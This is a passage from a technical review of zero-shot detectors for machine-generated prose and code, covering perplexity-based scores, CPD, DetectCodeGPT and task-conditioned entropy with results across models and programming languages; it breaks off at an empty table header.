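Perplexity makes the notice look far more machine-like. The ratio classifies both correctly, because a person is even more likely to write the notice than a machine is.

In practice nobody knows the human probabilities. Smirnov tested the explanation by gradually changing the score from plain log-probability to one like Fast-DetectGPT's, whose expected value partly stands in for the denominator. The bias against formal essays fell from an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.51, with the same steady decline across three sizes of GPT-2. Smirnov also estimated the denominator with a GPT-2 model further trained on human writing. The AUROC for separating machine text from formal essays rose from 0.805 to 0.907, though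 this used the best weight for the added term.

According to Smirnov, scores that remove the bias are worse at recognising text from unfamiliar generators. The difficulty arises because much current machine text is more predictable than professional writing. Between 74% and 98% of the output from commercial models of 2025 had lower perplexity than the median professional text of the same length.

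The choice of human texts for setting the threshold therefore matters a lot. Smirnov set eight trained detectors to flag 5% of informal human texts, then ran them on formal student essays. Four flagged 71% to 98% of the essays, and the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

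## Newer auto-regressive models: 23 versions tested on scientific writing

In practice, both the model and the decoding setting vary, and a journal editor screening manuscripts rarely knows which version an author used. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested detectors on 23 model versions released over about three years. All 23 write one token at a time, yet Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed more than two-thirds of the output of every version.

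### The corpus and the detection rates

The human texts are 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. Each model first reduced every abstract to bullet points. In a separate request, it then received only the bullet points, with instructions to expand them into one paragraph of at most 250 words. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Meta. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Claude because of Anthropic's terms for using its output, and they did not test Gemini. All 23 versions sampled at temperature 1, so differences in temperature can't explain the results.

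Binoculars used its usual pair of Falcon-7B models, and Fast-DetectGPT used only GPT-Neo. Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of 5,000 other human abstracts from the same journal, so neither detector was at a disadvantage from a threshold set on unrelated texts.

Across the 23 versions, the median AUROC was 0.67 for Binoculars and 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT. At the 1% false positive rate, the median detection rate was 2.5% for Binoculars and 4.3% for Fast-DetectGPT. Some of the individual rates were:

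| Version | Date | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30.3% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

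Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were worse overall at detecting text from the newer versions. The median detection rate of Binoculars was 9.4% for the 11 versions before GPT-5 and below 1% for the 12 versions from GPT-5 onwards, where the highest rate was 3.4%. The median for Fast-DetectGPT fell from 8.5% to 2.6%. The decline was not steady, since GPT-4, the oldest version, was about as hard to detect as GPT-5. On nine versions, Binoculars flagged less than 1% of the rewrites, so it was more likely to flag a human abstract than a machine-written one.

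### The rewrites are still recognisable

Other detectors can still distinguish the rewrites from human abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify abstracts. When the training examples came from the version under test, its median detection rate was 99.9%, again at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector that only counts which words occur in each sentence reached 92.9%. The rewrites therefore differ from human writing in their vocabulary, and the probability scores miss most of this difference.

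Trained classifiers have their own problem with new models. A classifier trained on OpenAI's earlier versions caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites, and one trained on Meta's earlier versions caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. For the other 18 versions that had predecessors, detection stayed above 85%. To find out what separates easy transitions from hard ones, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies $P$ and $Q$ of each pair of versions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

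$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical word frequencies and 1 for texts that share no words. The larger the divergence between two versions, the worse a classifier trained on one detected text from the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

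How hard a version is to detect also depends on the detector. Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use, missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, while Binoculars missed nearly all of them. But Pangram missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as machine-generated.

### Rewriting compared with writing from scratch

The best-supported explanation for the low rates is the task. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *DetectZoo*, reran published detection experiments with a common set of software tools. In one of them, six models worked on the same collection of news articles in four ways: they rewrote human articles, polished them, expanded them or generated articles of their own. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT was:

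| Generator | Rewrite | Polish | Expand | Generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With the same models and detector, the average falls from 0.97 for generated articles to 0.45 for rewritten ones. Plain log-probability falls from 0.87 to 0.46. For four of the six models, Fast-DetectGPT scores the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. The effect is weaker for stories, where the average for rewrites is 0.70.

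The two-step task in the 23-version experiment probably falls between rewriting and expanding, because the model writes its own full sentences from someone else's content. Lighter editing may be even harder to detect. On a subset of 500 abstracts, the RoBERTa classifiers had a median detection rate of 97.3% for the two-step task, but 75.9% when the prompt simply asked the model to improve the text's clarity and coherence. Nakajima and Mizuno did not repeat this comparison with Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT.

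Detection also depends on subject matter. In another of the reruns by Ebrahimi and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.91 on GPT-4's news articles and 0.96 on its stories, but only 0.69 on its medical texts. For ChatGPT, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on medical texts. Machine-generated scientific abstracts are therefore likely to be hard to detect even when they haven't been rewritten.

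News and stories by commercial models from 2024 were still easy to detect. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.92 on GPT-4o's news and 0.99 on its stories, and 0.99 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's news and 0.98 on its stories. Smirnov's finding that commercial models from 2025 mostly write more predictably than professionals supports this. But *DetectZoo* includes no text generator newer than 2024, so it can't show how well Fast-DetectGPT would do on original prose by GPT-5.6 or by the Claude and Gemini models of 2026.

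### Prompts and reasoning that the scorer never sees

A rewrite is an extreme case of a hidden prompt, because the prompt contains nearly everything the text is going to say. Let $X$ be the text and $C$ the prompt. Even a scorer that knew the generator perfectly, but not the prompt, would have an expected total surprise of

$$H(X) = H(X \mid C) + I(X;C)$$

where $H(X \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the prompt is known, and the mutual information $I(X;C)$ measures how much the text reveals about its prompt. For a rewrite, $I(X;C)$ is large. Nakajima and Mizuno compared each rewrite with its original by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. The average was between 0.90 and 0.95 for every version, against 0.11 for two unrelated abstracts.

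Suppose an abstract has 200 tokens, of which 40 carry the names, numbers and findings. The average surprise per token, in nats, might be:

| | Human abstract | Machine rewrite | Machine text from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 content tokens | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 160 other tokens | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Log-perplexity | 2.80 | 2.48 | 1.88 |

A model that writes from scratch can choose content that is likely in its own distribution, while a model that rewrites has to keep the human author's findings, which are as surprising in the rewrite as in the original. In this example, that reduces the gap in log-perplexity from 0.92 to 0.32. Keeping the findings doesn't explain why some rewrites look less machine-like than the originals. This may happen when the original already uses the most natural wording, so that an instruction to rewrite pushes the model towards something less natural.

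Hidden reasoning can be treated as part of $C$. The GPT-5 models produce reasoning tokens before the abstract, and the abstract depends on these tokens, but the detector doesn't receive them. The whole sequence is still auto-regressive, but the equipartition theorem then applies to the reasoning and the abstract together, scored with the original prompt. This could explain the low detection rates from GPT-5 onwards, but the experiment didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, and GPT-4, which has no separate reasoning stage, was just as hard to detect.

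### Failures on original text, and the age of the scorer

Rewriting can't be the whole explanation, because Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also fail on some text that models write from scratch. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both detectors on GEN, a benchmark of abstracts, Reddit posts, stories, how-to articles and encyclopedia entries written by eight open models. The overall AUROC was 0.46 for Binoculars and 0.47 for Fast-DetectGPT, and both detectors scored below 0.5 on text from the same five models.

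Even closely related models can differ in whether their text is more or less predictable than human text. Plain log-probability had an AUROC of 0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the machine texts were almost always less predictable than the human ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that OpenAI released at the same time, the AUROC was 0.78, so the machine texts were usually more predictable. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning alone doesn't determine whether the output looks predictable. The generator's age doesn't determine it either, since Llama 3.1-8B, from 2024, is among the five models that both detectors fail on.

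Older scoring models make detection somewhat less accurate. Tang and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on GEN, using the same model for sampling and scoring. The AUROC was 0.26 with GPT-Neo, 0.43 with Falcon-7B and 0.46 with Llama-3.1-8B. Plain log-probability improved from 0.37 with GPT-Neo to 0.54 with Llama-3.1-8B. The newer model helps, but both methods remain close to chance. Replacing GPT-Neo would therefore probably not be enough to make Fast-DetectGPT work on the 23 versions, though nobody has tried a newer scorer on those abstracts.

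### Preference training can work in either direction

Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three stages of the same model, Llama-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that then had RLHF. They used 100 machine texts and 100 human texts per test. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was:

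| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Answering technical questions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

For the first task, training made the output longer and more repetitive, and Fast-DetectGPT detected it better after each stage. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training on token probabilities. Fine-tuning alone tripled the average sentence length, and longer outputs were generally easier to detect. The human texts for this task were biomedical answers, while the models answered general requests, so the difference in subject may explain some of the separation. On the technical questions, where many answers contain code, detection became slightly worse, but the difference of 0.07 is uncertain with so few texts.

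The mathematics of RLHF allows both outcomes. The usual objective rewards preferred answers and penalises divergence from the fine-tuned model $\pi_0$. If training fully optimised it, the new model would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take the two-token model from earlier as $\pi_0$, with probabilities of 0.9 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, and let each answer be a single token. If the reward doubles the relative weight of *a*, its probability rises to 0.947, and a scorer that still uses 0.9 and 0.1 expects 0.32 bits per token instead of 0.469. If the reward doubles the weight of *b*, the expected log-perplexity rises to 0.73 bits. Preference training therefore lowers perplexity when people prefer what the scorer already finds likely, and raises it when they prefer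 something unusual.

### Changing how much context the scorer reads

Tang and colleagues propose a score that remains useful on much of the text where the older ones fail. Their method, Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), keeps the text unchanged and computes each token's probability twice with the same model. The distribution $p_t$ uses all the preceding tokens, while $q_t$ uses only the last one. The gain from the earlier context, and the gain that the scorer's own predictions imply, are

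$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)}, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_w p_t(w) \log \frac{p_t(w)}{q_t(w)} = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

The detector adds up $\Delta_t - \mu_t$ over the text and divides the sum by its standard deviation under the scorer's predictions. A high score counts as evidence of machine writing.

For example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 after the full context "So long and thanks for", while "the" had 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose that after "for" alone, the probabilities were 0.02, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.18. The earlier words then raise the log-probability of "all" by 3.09 and lower that of "the" by 0.60. Subtracting the expected gain of 1.05 gives a score contribution of $+2.04$ for "all" and $-1.65$ for "the". A plain perplexity detector would hardly distinguish the two, because both are likely in the full context.

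Tang and colleagues used Falcon-7B and tested CPD on GEN and two other benchmarks. DetectRL-X has text by DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. HART covers six models from before 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On unedited texts, the AUROC and the share of machine texts detected at a false positive rate of 5% were:

| Benchmark | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
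| GEN | 0.46 (23.8%) | 0.47 (26.5%) | 0.94 (80.3%) |
| DetectRL-X | 0.68 (9.2%) | 0.69 (15.7%) | 0.92 (65.6%) |
| HART | 0.91 (85.8%) | 0.91 (84.3%) | 0.98 (93.0%) |

CPD averaged 0.948 over the three benchmarks, compared with 0.779 for the best of the seven other detectors. CPD doesn't depend on a recent scorer, since it still reached 0.92 on GEN with GPT-Neo.

The gain has a revealing source. Each token's contribution splits into two parts:

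$$\Delta_t - \mu_t = \Big[\log p_t(x_t) - \sum_w p_t(w)\log p_t(w)\Big] - \Big[\log q_t(x_t) - \sum_w p_t(w)\log q_t(w)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the quantity that Fast-DetectGPT uses with a single model. On GEN, its average separates human from machine text with an AUROC of only 0.42. The second bracket, with its sign reversed, reaches 0.93 by itself, and still reaches 0.92 when $q_t$ is replaced with one fixed set of average token probabilities. The machine texts in GEN therefore contain words that are rarer in general than the scorer predicts at those positions. Rare words raise perplexity, which helps explain why perplexity detectors misclassify these texts as human. On HART, the first bracket does better, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.65 for the second.

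CPD detected only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's texts at the 5% false positive rate. In DetectRL-X, its detection rate fell from 65.6% to 44.9% when a model polished the machine drafts, but rose to 99.9% when it expanded them. A threshold that Tang and colleagues chose for a 5% false positive rate on English text wrongly flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish. They tested neither the GPT-5 series nor the kind of rewritten abstracts on which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did poorly.

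## Code detectors that add whitespace or guess the task

Detectors that work well on machine-written stories often do little better than guessing on machine-written programs, even though code models write one token at a time, as chatbots do. The programming language determines the grammar and the task determines what the program must do, so a programmer, human or machine, has even less freedom than a model rewriting an abstract, which must keep someone else's findings.

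### Forced and free tokens

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, use the example of a function that must return true if every number in a list `l` is below a threshold `t`. A working body is:

```
for elem in l:
    if elem >= t:
        return False
return True
```

If each line break counts as one token together with the indentation after it, the body has 17 tokens. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

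| What determines the token | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and earlier code | `in`, both colons and the line breaks after them, the second `elem` | 6 |
| The task | `l`, `if`, `>=`, `t`, `return`, `False`, the next line break, `return`, `True` | 9 |
| The writer | `for`, the first `elem` | 2 |

Another writer might have started with `return all(` or called the loop variable `x`. Once those two choices are made, nearly everything else follows.

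Forced tokens shrink the difference in log-perplexity between model-written and human-written code. Suppose a free token has an average surprise of 1.5 nats if the model generated it and 2.5 if a person wrote it, and a forced token has 0.1 in either case. The log-perplexity of this body is then 0.26 for the model and 0.38 for the person, a gap of 0.12. If half of the tokens were free, the gap would be 0.5.

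Lee and colleagues also sorted the tokens in the output of StarCoder, a code model, by type and kept only those above an entropy threshold. As they raised the threshold, the share of names among the kept tokens rose from 26% to 63%, while the share of indentation and line breaks fell to almost nothing.

### Near chance on HumanEval and MBPP

Lee and colleagues mainly aimed to develop a watermark, which makes a model favour a secret set of tokens that a detector can later count. For comparison, they ran existing detectors on StarCoder's unwatermarked answers to two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (500 problems). Log-probability, log-rank and DetectGPT all had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57, even though StarCoder wrote at temperature 0.2, which normally makes prose easy to detect.

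Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons besides low entropy. The answers were short, averaging 59 tokens on HumanEval and 49 on MBPP. Also, even when a code model filled in one line at a time, most of DetectGPT's rewrites were either identical to the original or no longer worked. An identical rewrite adds nothing to DetectGPT's score, and a broken one lowers the probability of human and machine code alike.

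Longer programs were easier to detect. On ClassEval, where the solutions are whole classes averaging 352 tokens, log-probability reached 0.847. An instruction-tuned version of StarCoder generated those programs, so length may not be the only reason.

The watermark worked once it skipped low-entropy tokens. On HumanEval, detection had an AUROC of 0.943, and the share of programs that ran correctly fell only from 33.4% to 32.6%. The few high-entropy tokens in a short program can therefore carry a strong signal if a watermark adds one. In a separate test on MBPP programs, renaming every variable reduced the AUROC to about 0.8.

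Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assaying the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, compared code with other kinds of text. GPT-2 XL continued the first 30 tokens of human documents, and the same model scored the results:

| | Python code | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 2.01 | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| AUROC, log-probability | 0.710 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.965 |
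| AUROC, log-rank | 0.748 | 0.906 | 0.943 | 0.976 |
| AUROC, DetectGPT | 0.555 | 0.767 | 0.816 | 0.913 |

Detection improves with entropy in every row, which fits the dilution argument, but four kinds of text are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in more than entropy. Mixing kinds of text can also make detection worse than chance. When the human texts were programs and the machine texts were stories, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.348, so the programs usually looked more machine-like than the stories.

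### DetectCodeGPT: adding spaces and blank lines

If the task fixes most of the code, a detector can concentrate on choices that don't affect what the program does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Between Lines of Code*, looked for such choices in 10,000 Python functions from open-source projects. They gave CodeLlama-7B the first line and comment of each function, had it write the body, and compared the result with the human version. At temperature 0.2, the average surprise per token was:

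| Token type | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 1.13 | 2.74 | 1.61 |
| Comments | 1.50 | 3.03 | 1.53 |
| Operators | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| Literal values | 0.51 | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| Brackets and punctuation | 0.87 | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| Keywords | 1.70 | 2.13 | 0.43 |
| Names | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Names have the smallest gap, even though StarCoder's predictions were least certain for them. This is probably because a name is chosen freely only the first time it appears and is repeated after that. Whitespace shows the opposite pattern. A model may predict the next line break with near certainty, but a person can still put it somewhere else. Shi and colleagues conclude that models lay out code more regularly than people do.

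Their detector, DetectCodeGPT, keeps DetectGPT's comparison with altered versions but changes only the layout:

1. It chooses at random between adding spaces and adding line breaks.
2. For spaces, it picks half of the possible places and inserts a random number at each, three on average.
3. For line breaks, it picks half of the lines and adds a random number after each, two on average.
4. It repeats this to make 50 altered versions.
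5. It compares them with the original by NPR, the log-rank ratio from *DetectLLM*.

A high score counts as evidence of machine writing because random spacing should disrupt a model's regular layout more than a person's already irregular one. The added whitespace also usually leaves the program working, whereas DetectGPT's rewrites often break it.

The NPR divides by the log-rank of the original code, which is lower for machine code, so it can differ between machine and human code even when the alterations affect both equally. In the CodeLlama sample, the average log-rank was 0.32 for machine code and 0.81 for human code. If the extra whitespace raised both by 0.40, the NPR would be $0.72/0.32 = 2.3$ for the machine code and $1.21/0.81 = 1.5$ for the human code. DetectCodeGPT is therefore partly a log-rank detector, and log-rank is the right baseline to compare it with.

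Shi and colleagues tested it on functions from two open-source collections, CodeSearchNet and The Stack. Six code models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters wrote up to 128 tokens per function, and each model scored its own output. Averaged over the models and collections, with 500 pairs of human and machine functions for each combination, the AUROC was:

| Score | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1.0 |
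|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| NPR with rewrites by a code model | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Log-probability | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| DetectCodeGPT | 0.91 | 0.75 |

DetectCodeGPT averaged 0.831 overall, and log-rank averaged 0.772. Adding whitespace helped, but at the low temperature log-rank alone already detected most of what DetectCodeGPT did. These results are much better than those on HumanEval and MBPP. The functions come from real projects, where programmers have more room to differ than in a short exercise.

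For code that CodeLlama generated from The Stack at temperature 0.2, adding only line breaks gave an AUROC of 0.870, and adding both spaces and line breaks gave 0.885. Rewriting with a code model gave 0.544. Using 20 altered versions worked almost as well as using 50, but using 10 gave only 0.654.

Detection could also work when one model scored code that another had generated. With StarCoder as the scorer, it reached 0.93 on StarCoder's own code, 0.92 on WizardCoder's and 0.87 on CodeLlama's, but did worse on CodeGen2's. One published example shows a more basic weakness: DetectCodeGPT and the baselines all labelled a function as machine-written when a person had written it with neat, consistent spacing.

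### Guessing the task

When a detector is given only the code, its score mixes uncertainty about what the program is for with uncertainty about how its author will write it. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by giving the scorer a description of the task.

The first experiment compared CodeLlama-7B's answers to MBPP programming problems and Llama 3.1 8B's stories with human versions, cutting every text to 200 characters. Each generator scored its own texts and the human versions by average entropy. Without the prompts, the scores of human and machine stories differed, but those of human and machine programs overlapped heavily. Giving the scorer the original task as well made human and machine text easier to separate in both cases.

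A scorer that doesn't know the task $t$ in effect averages its predictions over all the tasks that the code so far could belong to:

$$p(w \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_t p(t \mid x_{<i})\, p(w \mid x_{<i}, t)$$

The entropy of this mixture splits in the same way as the surprise of a text with a hidden prompt:

$$H(w \mid x_{<i}) = H(w \mid x_{<i}, t) + I(w; t \mid x_{<i})$$

The second part, the information that the next token gives about the task, can completely hide a difference in the first.

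Suppose a program's opening lines fit four equally likely tasks, and each task requires a different operator next. If the opening is typical of the model and the model knows the task, it gives the right operator a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. If a person wrote an unusual opening, these probabilities are 0.70 and 0.10. Without the task, both cases average out to 0.25 for every operator. The entropies in nats are:

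| Opening | Task unknown | Task known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the model | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Unusual | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

The two programs look identical until the scorer is given the task. Entropy at each position doesn't depend on the token chosen there, so the author's habits affect it only by changing the model's later predictions.

In practice the detector doesn't have the task either, so approximated task conditioning (ATC) has a model guess it. The model reads the code and writes a one-line description that would probably lead a language model to produce something similar. The detector puts this description in front of the code, computes the entropy at each code token, and repeats the process for $N$ descriptions:

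$$\text{ATC}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in M} H_j(t_i)$$

Here $M$ is the set of $m$ code tokens, and $H_j(t_i)$ is the entropy at position $j$ when description $t_i$ precedes the code. A low value counts as evidence of machine writing. Comments stay in the context but don't count towards the average, because they often describe the task.

The guessed task can be worded differently from the original. One problem in APPS, a collection of programming problems, tells a story about assigning Rebel spaceships to bases. The solution only checks whether two numbers are equal, and CodeLlama described it that way. Its predictions for the code were similar whether it was given the story or its own description.

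### How well the guess works

Ashkenazi and colleagues used the 500 MBPP test problems and 3,765 problems from APPS, whose human solutions come from a wide range of users. Seven models wrote the machine solutions, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They reasoned step by step before giving their final code, and the detector saw neither the reasoning nor the prompt. With CodeLlama-7B as the scorer, the average AUROC was:

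| Score | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy without a task | 0.558 | 0.518 |
| Log-probability without a task | 0.751 | 0.658 |
| DetectCodeGPT | 0.769 | 0.725 |
| ATC, one guess | 0.919 | 0.901 |
| ATC, four guesses | 0.935 | 0.925 |
| Entropy with the original task | 0.920 | 0.925 |

Entropy improves from nearly useless to the highest-scoring method in the table. Replacing the original task with a single guess barely lowers the score on MBPP and lowers it by 0.024 on APPS. With four guesses, the method also had average AUROCs above 0.9 for C++ and Java.

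Conditioning also helps other scores, but less. On APPS, with the larger CodeLlama-13B as the scorer and one guess, the AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.808 for log-probability and from 0.484 to 0.914 for entropy. Most of the signal does not depend on comments, since removing them all before scoring made no real difference on MBPP and lowered the AUROC on APPS from 0.938 to 0.907 with four guesses.

Short, accurate descriptions worked better than long ones or pseudocode. This makes sense because a description that spells out every step also determines some of the choices that distinguish one author from another. A description that contained the whole program would make human and machine code equally predictable.

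The detection rates look less impressive than the AUROCs. At a false positive rate of 10%, ATC with CodeLlama-7B and four guesses at the task found about 79% of the machine programs on both collections, compared with 33% on MBPP and 27% on APPS for plain log-probability. That false positive rate would mean accusing one honest student in ten. All the programs solve exercises or competition problems, and Ashkenazi and colleagues warn that the task may be harder to guess for code from specialised projects.

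### Layout, comments and the code itself

DetectCodeGPT implies that much of the signal lies in layout, and ATC implies that it lies in how the author carries out a known task. The evidence on layout depends heavily on which collection of programs is tested. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 500,000 programs using simple measurements of style and structure. It reached an AUROC of 0.995, and its most useful measurements included indentation and the share of blank lines. The training and test programs came from the same benchmark, so the classifier may have learned formatting differences between human and machine code that are specific to that benchmark.

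*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker layout signal in code by newer models. GPT-5.6 summarised human files as specifications, and then GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GLM-5.2 wrote new files from those specifications alone. Further tests used other models, as well as files in which machine code completed, edited or replaced human code. A classifier given only whitespace averaged 0.60.

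DetectCodeGPT averaged 0.518 on the same tests, and five other zero-shot scores, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, averaged between 0.475 and 0.488. Files that were still mostly human-written lower these averages, but even on files that a model had written in full, the six scores detected almost nothing at a false positive rate of 1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that machine code written from a specification is not more predictable than human code. On two other benchmarks, though, DetectCodeGPT had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.70.

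*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) also reports that DetectCodeGPT failed, in this case by labelling nearly every program as machine-written. Djire attributes this to changes in code models, but Shi and colleagues had successfully tested the detector on two of the same generators, StarCoder and Code Llama. A badly placed threshold is a more likely explanation. The test also included only 18 human-written programs.

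The new files contain a signal that zero-shot scores miss. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small code model on human files and another on machine files, then averaged the log-ratio of the two copies' probabilities over each file's tokens. This ratio had an AUROC of 0.838, while the log-probability from the machine-trained copy alone had 0.522. As in Smirnov's experiments on formal prose, the missing information was how predictable the text would be for a human writer. Estimating this took thousands of labelled files, so the method isn't zero-shot.

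Removing all formatting lowered this detector's AUROC by only 3.5 points. The AUROC was 0.787 with comments alone and 0.744 with code tokens alone, so both carry part of the signal. Comments matter more when false accusations have to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, removing them lowered the detection rate from 47% to 21%. Xu and colleagues did not test ATC, and the earlier experiments on ATC used no generator newer than GPT-4o mini, so we still don't know how well guessing the task works on code written by 2026 models.

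## Perplexity tested on code in eight programming languages

Shi and colleagues tested DetectCodeGPT only on Python, and mostly with each model scoring its own code. A teacher checking assignments may get programs in several languages, written by a commercial model whose probabilities only the company can see. Xu and colleagues tested perplexity under these harder conditions in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, first posted in December 2024. They found it works well only for C, C++ and long programs, but they still recommend it when the generator is unknown. They expect it to stay useful as long as code models write one token at a time.

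### Puzzles, scores and scorers

The human programs come from CodeNet, IBM's public collection of solutions submitted to programming puzzles. Xu and colleagues kept 729 puzzles that had solutions in all eight languages and at least one human solution of 30 lines or more. For each puzzle and language, they picked two human solutions at random, correct or not, and had GPT-3.5 write two more. This gave $729 \times 8 \times 2 = 11{,}664$ human programs and as many by GPT-3.5. Each test used 500 human programs and 500 GPT-3.5 programs, chosen at random.

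The study used eight scores. Five need only the program: log-probability, entropy, rank, log-rank and LRR. The other three, DetectGPT, NPR and DetectCodeGPT, compare the program with 50 altered versions of it. NPR used the same whitespace changes as DetectCodeGPT here, so the two gave almost the same results. Six code models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters served as scorers. None of them was GPT-3.5, the model that generated the code.

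For comparison, they ran three classifiers trained on labelled programs. GPTSniffer is a fine-tuned version of CodeBERT, a small language model for code. The other two, one for C and one for Python, use hand-designed features.

### Results by language

Eight scores and six scorers make 48 detectors per language. The table gives the best of them, the average of the same score over all six scorers, and GPTSniffer's result, all as AUROC:

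| Language | Best detector | Best | Average over scorers | GPTSniffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | DetectCodeGPT, Phi-1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| C | DetectCodeGPT, Phi-1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| C# | log-probability, Phi-1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Rust | log-probability, Phi-1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Java | DetectCodeGPT, Phi-1 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Ruby | NPR, WizardCoder | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
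| Go | log-probability, Phi-1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Python | NPR, Phi-1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The averages are closer to what a user can expect, because choosing the best of 48 detectors requires labelled programs. Only C and C++ average above 0.75.

The most striking failure was on Python. DetectCodeGPT averaged 0.58 on these puzzles, compared with 0.83 on Python functions from real projects when models scored their own code.

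Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each language leaves to the programmer. To find a median, a Python programmer calls a library function, while a C programmer has to sort the numbers and pick the middle one. The C version has more room for personal style, and Python's conventions also lead programmers to the same short solutions.

This fits C, C++ and Python, but not the whole table. C# and Java also have large standard libraries, and their best results are 0.90 and 0.86. Go is closer to C in how much the programmer writes by hand, but its average is even lower than Python's. One likely reason is that Go's official formatter gives most Go code the same layout, which leaves little for a whitespace-based score to measure. GPTSniffer still reached 0.94 on Go, so GPT-3.5's Go programs do differ from human ones.

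Program length may also explain part of the pattern. The collection has no long Python solutions, and the language tests did not match human and machine programs for length. About 75% of GPT-3.5's solutions had fewer than 30 lines, compared with 35% of the human ones. Short programs tend to have higher perplexity, so this difference makes machine code look more like human code.

### Length and speed

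In a separate test, Xu and colleagues grouped the programs by number of lines, so that human and machine programs in each group had comparable lengths:

| Program length | Best detector | Log-probability, average over scorers | GPTSniffer |
|---|---|---|---|
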